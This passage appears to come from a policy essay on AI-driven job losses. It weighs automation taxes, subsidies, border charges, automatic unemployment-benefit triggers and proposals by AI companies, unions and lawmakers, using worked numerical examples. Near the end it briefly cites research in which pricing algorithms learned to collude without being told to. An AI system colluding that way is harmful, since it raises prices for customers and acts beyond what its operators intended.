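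A law requiring severance pay of 0.20 per automated task would have the same effect as the tax in the last row, since the firm pays the same amount to the same person. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas classify severance as a partial remedy because they also count it as a cost when they work out what is best for firms. Their conclusion that only a tax works is therefore too narrow, because any compulsory charge on each automated task would slow automation.

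The government doesn't need to get the rate exactly right. If it returned the revenue to firms, a tax at half the correct rate would raise their gain from 2.2 to 5.1, compared with 6.1 at the correct rate. But a tax at twice the correct rate would leave them no better off than no tax.

The rate also depends heavily on how much workers spend on the industry's products. If claims handlers spent 2 per cent of their income on insurance, rather than the 50 per cent in the example, the correct tax for insurers alone would be about 1 per cent of a wage. A tax as high as 28 per cent can be justified only by spending lost across the whole economy, and a central bank might replace some of that spending.

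Fornaro and Wolf prefer employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour, which support workers' incomes and hold down inflation by reducing firms' costs. In the five-firm example, a subsidy of 0.28 of a wage for each task that people still do would also reduce automation to 35 per cent. It would cost the government 18.2 wages per 100 tasks, whereas the tax would raise 9.8.

### When temporary help is enough

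In the invented city that illustrated Banerjee and Wang's theory, firms need help only until enough of them have rebuilt their teams. Suppose 30 of 100 firms still have teams. A firm with a team earns 72.8 a year and an automated firm earns 76, so a firm that expects no change has no reason to rebuild. The city then charges each automated firm 3 and divides the money among the firms with teams, which receive 7 each. A firm with a team now earns 79.8 a year, and an automated firm earns 73.

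As firms rebuild, local wages and sales rise. Once more than half of the firms have teams, a team pays for itself and the city can end the scheme. The scheme uses no public money, because the 70 payments of 3 cover the 30 payments of 7.

Rebuilding teams also has costs, such as recruitment and training. With a 5 per cent discount rate and a chance to reorganise every two years on average, workers and owners together would gain from rebuilding every team in this city unless it cost more than about 545 per team. That is over five years of a full team's salaries. Banerjee and Wang find that when teams are less valuable or more expensive to restore, it can be better to preserve the remaining ones, or to let automation continue if few are left.

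Temporary payments would not solve the layoff trap. Firms would automate again as soon as the payments ended, because in that trap keeping staff is no more profitable for a firm when its rivals hold back from automating.

California and China already have a similar scheme for carmakers, in which those that sell too few electric vehicles must buy credits from those that sell more. Banerjee and Wang report that Chinese carmakers paid one another 10.9 billion yuan in 2021, and that Tesla sold $6.5 billion of credits under these and similar schemes from 2023 to 2025. Officials can count electric cars, but a regulator would find it much harder to check whether a law firm had really kept a team, because the firm could keep people on its payroll and give them little to do.

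Measures that don't slow automation can still be worth having. With a basic income, the five firms would still automate 63 per cent of their tasks, but a displaced claims handler could pay her rent. A tax that maximised profits would still let firms automate 35 per cent of tasks. If the money went back to the firms, the people who used to do those tasks would recover only 30 per cent of their pay. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore describe basic income as a complement to the tax.

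### What to tax

If an insurer's software settles most small claims while its staff handle more disputes than before, it is hard to say how many tasks the insurer has automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think a tax authority could make a usable estimate from payroll records, purchases of AI and compulsory reports. An insurer founded around AI is a harder case, because it never employed the people whose work its software does. If the tax counted only eliminated jobs, this insurer would pay nothing and could undercut older ones.

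Governments can measure electricity or tokens more easily than the work machines do. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that Virginia has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. South Korea's so-called robot tax concerned a tax credit for investment in automation, so officials did not have to count what the robots did.

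These substitutes match job losses poorly. An insurer that used a million tokens to help its handlers write better letters would pay the same token tax as one that used a million tokens to replace its handlers. A laboratory using AI to search for new medicines would pay too. It is also unclear what counts as AI use. Faivre and Cen ask whether the electricity behind ordinary search results should count, since those results indirectly produce data for training AI.

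A charge on each automated task is better targeted, because it first stops the automation that saves firms least. With a charge of 0.28, a firm would keep a handler if AI saved less than 28 per cent of her pay. Under Levy Yeyati's queue argument, the case for postponing is strongest for this kind of automation. But if displaced workers soon moved into better-paid jobs, the best policy in the layoff trap model would be a subsidy instead.

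An American tax would have a procedural advantage over most other contested bills, which need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators. Faivre and Cen note that Congress can pass major tax bills through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

### When the work can move abroad

Suppose an insurer can use AI to do a claims handler's work domestically for 30 per cent of her pay, or hire a foreign contractor to do it with AI for 40 per cent. A tax on domestic automation equal to 28 per cent of her pay raises its cost to 58 per cent, so the insurer hires the contractor. The handler still loses her job, and the government collects nothing from the tax. An equal charge on the imported service would raise the contractor's price to 68 per cent, so the insurer would no longer save money by going abroad.

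Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest either international coordination or a border charge modelled on carbon policy. The European Union's carbon border charge, which applies to imports from 2026, is based on the emissions from making goods such as steel and cement. Customs officers can weigh steel, and its producer can document the emissions. A charge on automated work done abroad would be harder to apply, because a decision on an insurance claim looks the same whether a person or a machine made it.

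Licensing can give governments power over work done abroad. An insurance regulator could require every company that sells policies in the country to report how it handles claims, even if it handles them abroad. A government has much less power over a business that buys translations or marketing copy from abroad.

The global minimum tax is a useful precedent for joint action. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed to a minimum tax of 15 per cent on the profits of large multinational companies. If one country charges less, others can collect the difference, so a country gains little by undercutting the rest. The five firms in the layoff trap have no similar way to penalise a firm that stays out of an agreement. In January 2026, however, the countries in the tax agreement agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main cross-border rules after the United States objected. An automation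 tax would probably need the support of the United States, where several leading AI companies are based, and one large country could again demand an exception.

### Support that starts automatically

A legislature can vote in advance for support that begins when a statistic passes a threshold, so that nobody has to negotiate during a crisis. The choice of statistic and threshold determines whether the support arrives on time.

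Suppose the country with 100 million workers and 4.3 per cent unemployment pays unemployment benefit for 26 weeks, but extends it to 52 weeks when the three-month average unemployment rate is at least one percentage point above its lowest level in the past year. If AI raises the unemployment rate by 0.1 points a month, the average reaches the threshold after eleven months. If the figures take a month to publish, the extension begins after about a year. By then, people who lost their jobs in the first month will have been without benefits for six months.

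This rule works less well when unemployment rises more slowly. If unemployment climbs by 0.05 points a month, it is never more than about 0.6 points above its low of the past year. The extension would not start even after five years, when unemployment had reached 7.3 per cent. Adding a fixed threshold of 6 per cent would start it, but only after almost three years.

The rule could also extend benefits in a short recession that had nothing to do with AI. If a million people then drew half the average wage for three more months, the cost would be less than 0.1 per cent of a year's output, and most of them would need the money anyway. A false alarm would do more harm if it triggered a tax on automation. Firms might also rush to automate before the tax began as unemployment neared the threshold, and their layoffs could push unemployment over the threshold. The legislature could discourage this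 by also taxing tasks that firms had automated before the tax took effect.

The statistics themselves can be misleading. Brookings points out that in January 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of jobs in March 2025 by 898,000, so a rule based on that estimate would have relied for months on a figure that was much too high. Claims for unemployment benefit did not rise with unemployment in 2026, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, so a rule based on claims could react late. The *AI Disruption Plan* from the American think tank Third Way would expand support when layoffs spike, but early evidence suggests that employers using AI have cut hiring more than they have laid people off.

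Using several statistics would catch more kinds of job loss but also cause more false alarms. If each of three independent statistics gave a false alarm in 5 per cent of years, at least one would do so in 14 per cent of years. That rate is probably acceptable for unemployment benefit, but not for a tax that changes firms' investment plans.

### What companies, workers' advocates and lawmakers propose

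In a June 2026 policy framework for the United States, Anthropic (2026) ties its proposals to three levels of unemployment. At about 5 per cent, it wants investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, and tax credits for firms that move workers into new roles when they adopt AI. At about 10 per cent, it would extend unemployment benefits and make monthly payments to people who had exhausted them or could not find a first job. For unemployment above any previous peak, it lists taxes on tokens or computing as possibilities but does not yet recommend them.

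Anthropic also says that once unemployment reaches about 10 per cent, it would support rules to manage the pace of displacement, provided they bind every firm. It argues that a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others, which is close to the logic of the layoff trap. However, Anthropic sells the technology, and it would delay these rules until unemployment rose to a level the United States has reached only three times since the Second World War.

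By then it might be too late. If everyone in Levy Yeyati's queue counts as unemployed and unemployment starts at 4.3 per cent, it would pass 10 per cent after about a year and a half on his faster path, only months before displacement peaked. On the slower path it would stay below 9 per cent, so the rules would never apply, even though AI would displace 28 million of the country's 100 million workers.

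OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, published in April 2026, includes a public wealth fund, a shift of taxes towards capital, a formal say for workers in how employers use AI, and safety nets that expand automatically when disruption passes set thresholds. The Decoder reports that the full paper also proposes trials of a four-day week with no loss of pay. The paper suggests exploring taxes related to automated labour, but none of the twenty ideas would set a limit on automation. Two of them, affordable access to AI for everyone and faster expansion of the electricity grid, would help OpenAI sell more of its product.

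OpenAI calls the ideas in its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) "intentionally early and exploratory" and says it received more than 400 responses. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* notes the company's "existential financial interest" in widespread AI adoption, but says its ideas for redistribution provide a solid foundation.

Workers' advocates concentrate on unemployment insurance. In *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn’t*, written for the National Employment Law Project, Evermore (2026) argues that governments can act without knowing how many jobs AI will displace. *Solidarity Insurance*, from the research institute PERI at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, proposes covering contractors and people entering the labour market, and paying larger benefits for longer in downturns. It would also pay strikers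 and people who quit because AI had badly degraded their jobs. Those payments would strengthen workers and unions in disputes over how employers use AI, so employers have a reason to oppose the payments.

American lawmakers have mostly proposed ways to raise money. Faivre and Cen describe a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that takes data centres' energy use into account. Such proposals appeal to politicians because a few rich companies would pay and many voters would benefit. Sanders's tax would do little to slow automation, since an insurer would still save as much by replacing its claims handlers. China's non-binding guidelines, by contrast, address the pace of automation.

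AI companies, workers' advocates and Third Way all want unemployment support that expands automatically. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recommends starting with unemployment insurance because it already exists in all 50 states, whereas a basic income would need a new system. Income support is also easier for AI companies to accept than limits on automation, because it does not reduce their sales.

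### Whether AI could help people agree

AI agents could make it easier to find partners, draft contracts and check that everyone keeps to them. This would help most where each firm wants to do what the others do. In the invented city, an agent could collect firms' promises to rebuild their teams, with the promises taking effect only once 60 of the 100 firms have signed. Signing would carry little risk, because a rebuilt team is profitable when that many firms have one.

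Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that even free bargaining would not solve the layoff trap, because each firm would still earn more by automating. But AI auditors might let firms check how much their rivals automate, and the five firms could then sign an enforceable contract to cap automation at 35 per cent, valid only if all five joined. A firm that refused would apparently gain 2.2 instead of 6.1.

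But the condition is not believable, because if one firm refused, the other four would still do better with a contract among themselves than with none. The firm outside it would gain 8.1, so each firm has a reason to hold out. Competition law might also forbid rivals to agree on how much to automate, so a government would probably have to impose the limit.

Some evidence suggests that software can sustain cooperation between rivals. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to collude without being told to. But that cooperation harms customers, and setting a price is much simpler than agreeing how to reorganise an office. Gondauri and Batiashvili argue in *The Agentic Economy* (2026) that AI can reduce the time people spend on searches and documents while adding costs for errors, audits and human intervention. They do not measure whether the savings exceed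 these costs, and they note that the detailed data needed to study delegation to AI do not yet exist worldwide.

The case for using AI in administration is stronger, because an agency can adopt it without first settling a dispute between firms. AI could help states replace old benefit software, check identities and process claims. People would still have to correct its mistakes. If it decided 5 million claims and got 99 per cent right, 50,000 people would receive a wrong decision, and some of them would have no other income while they appealed.
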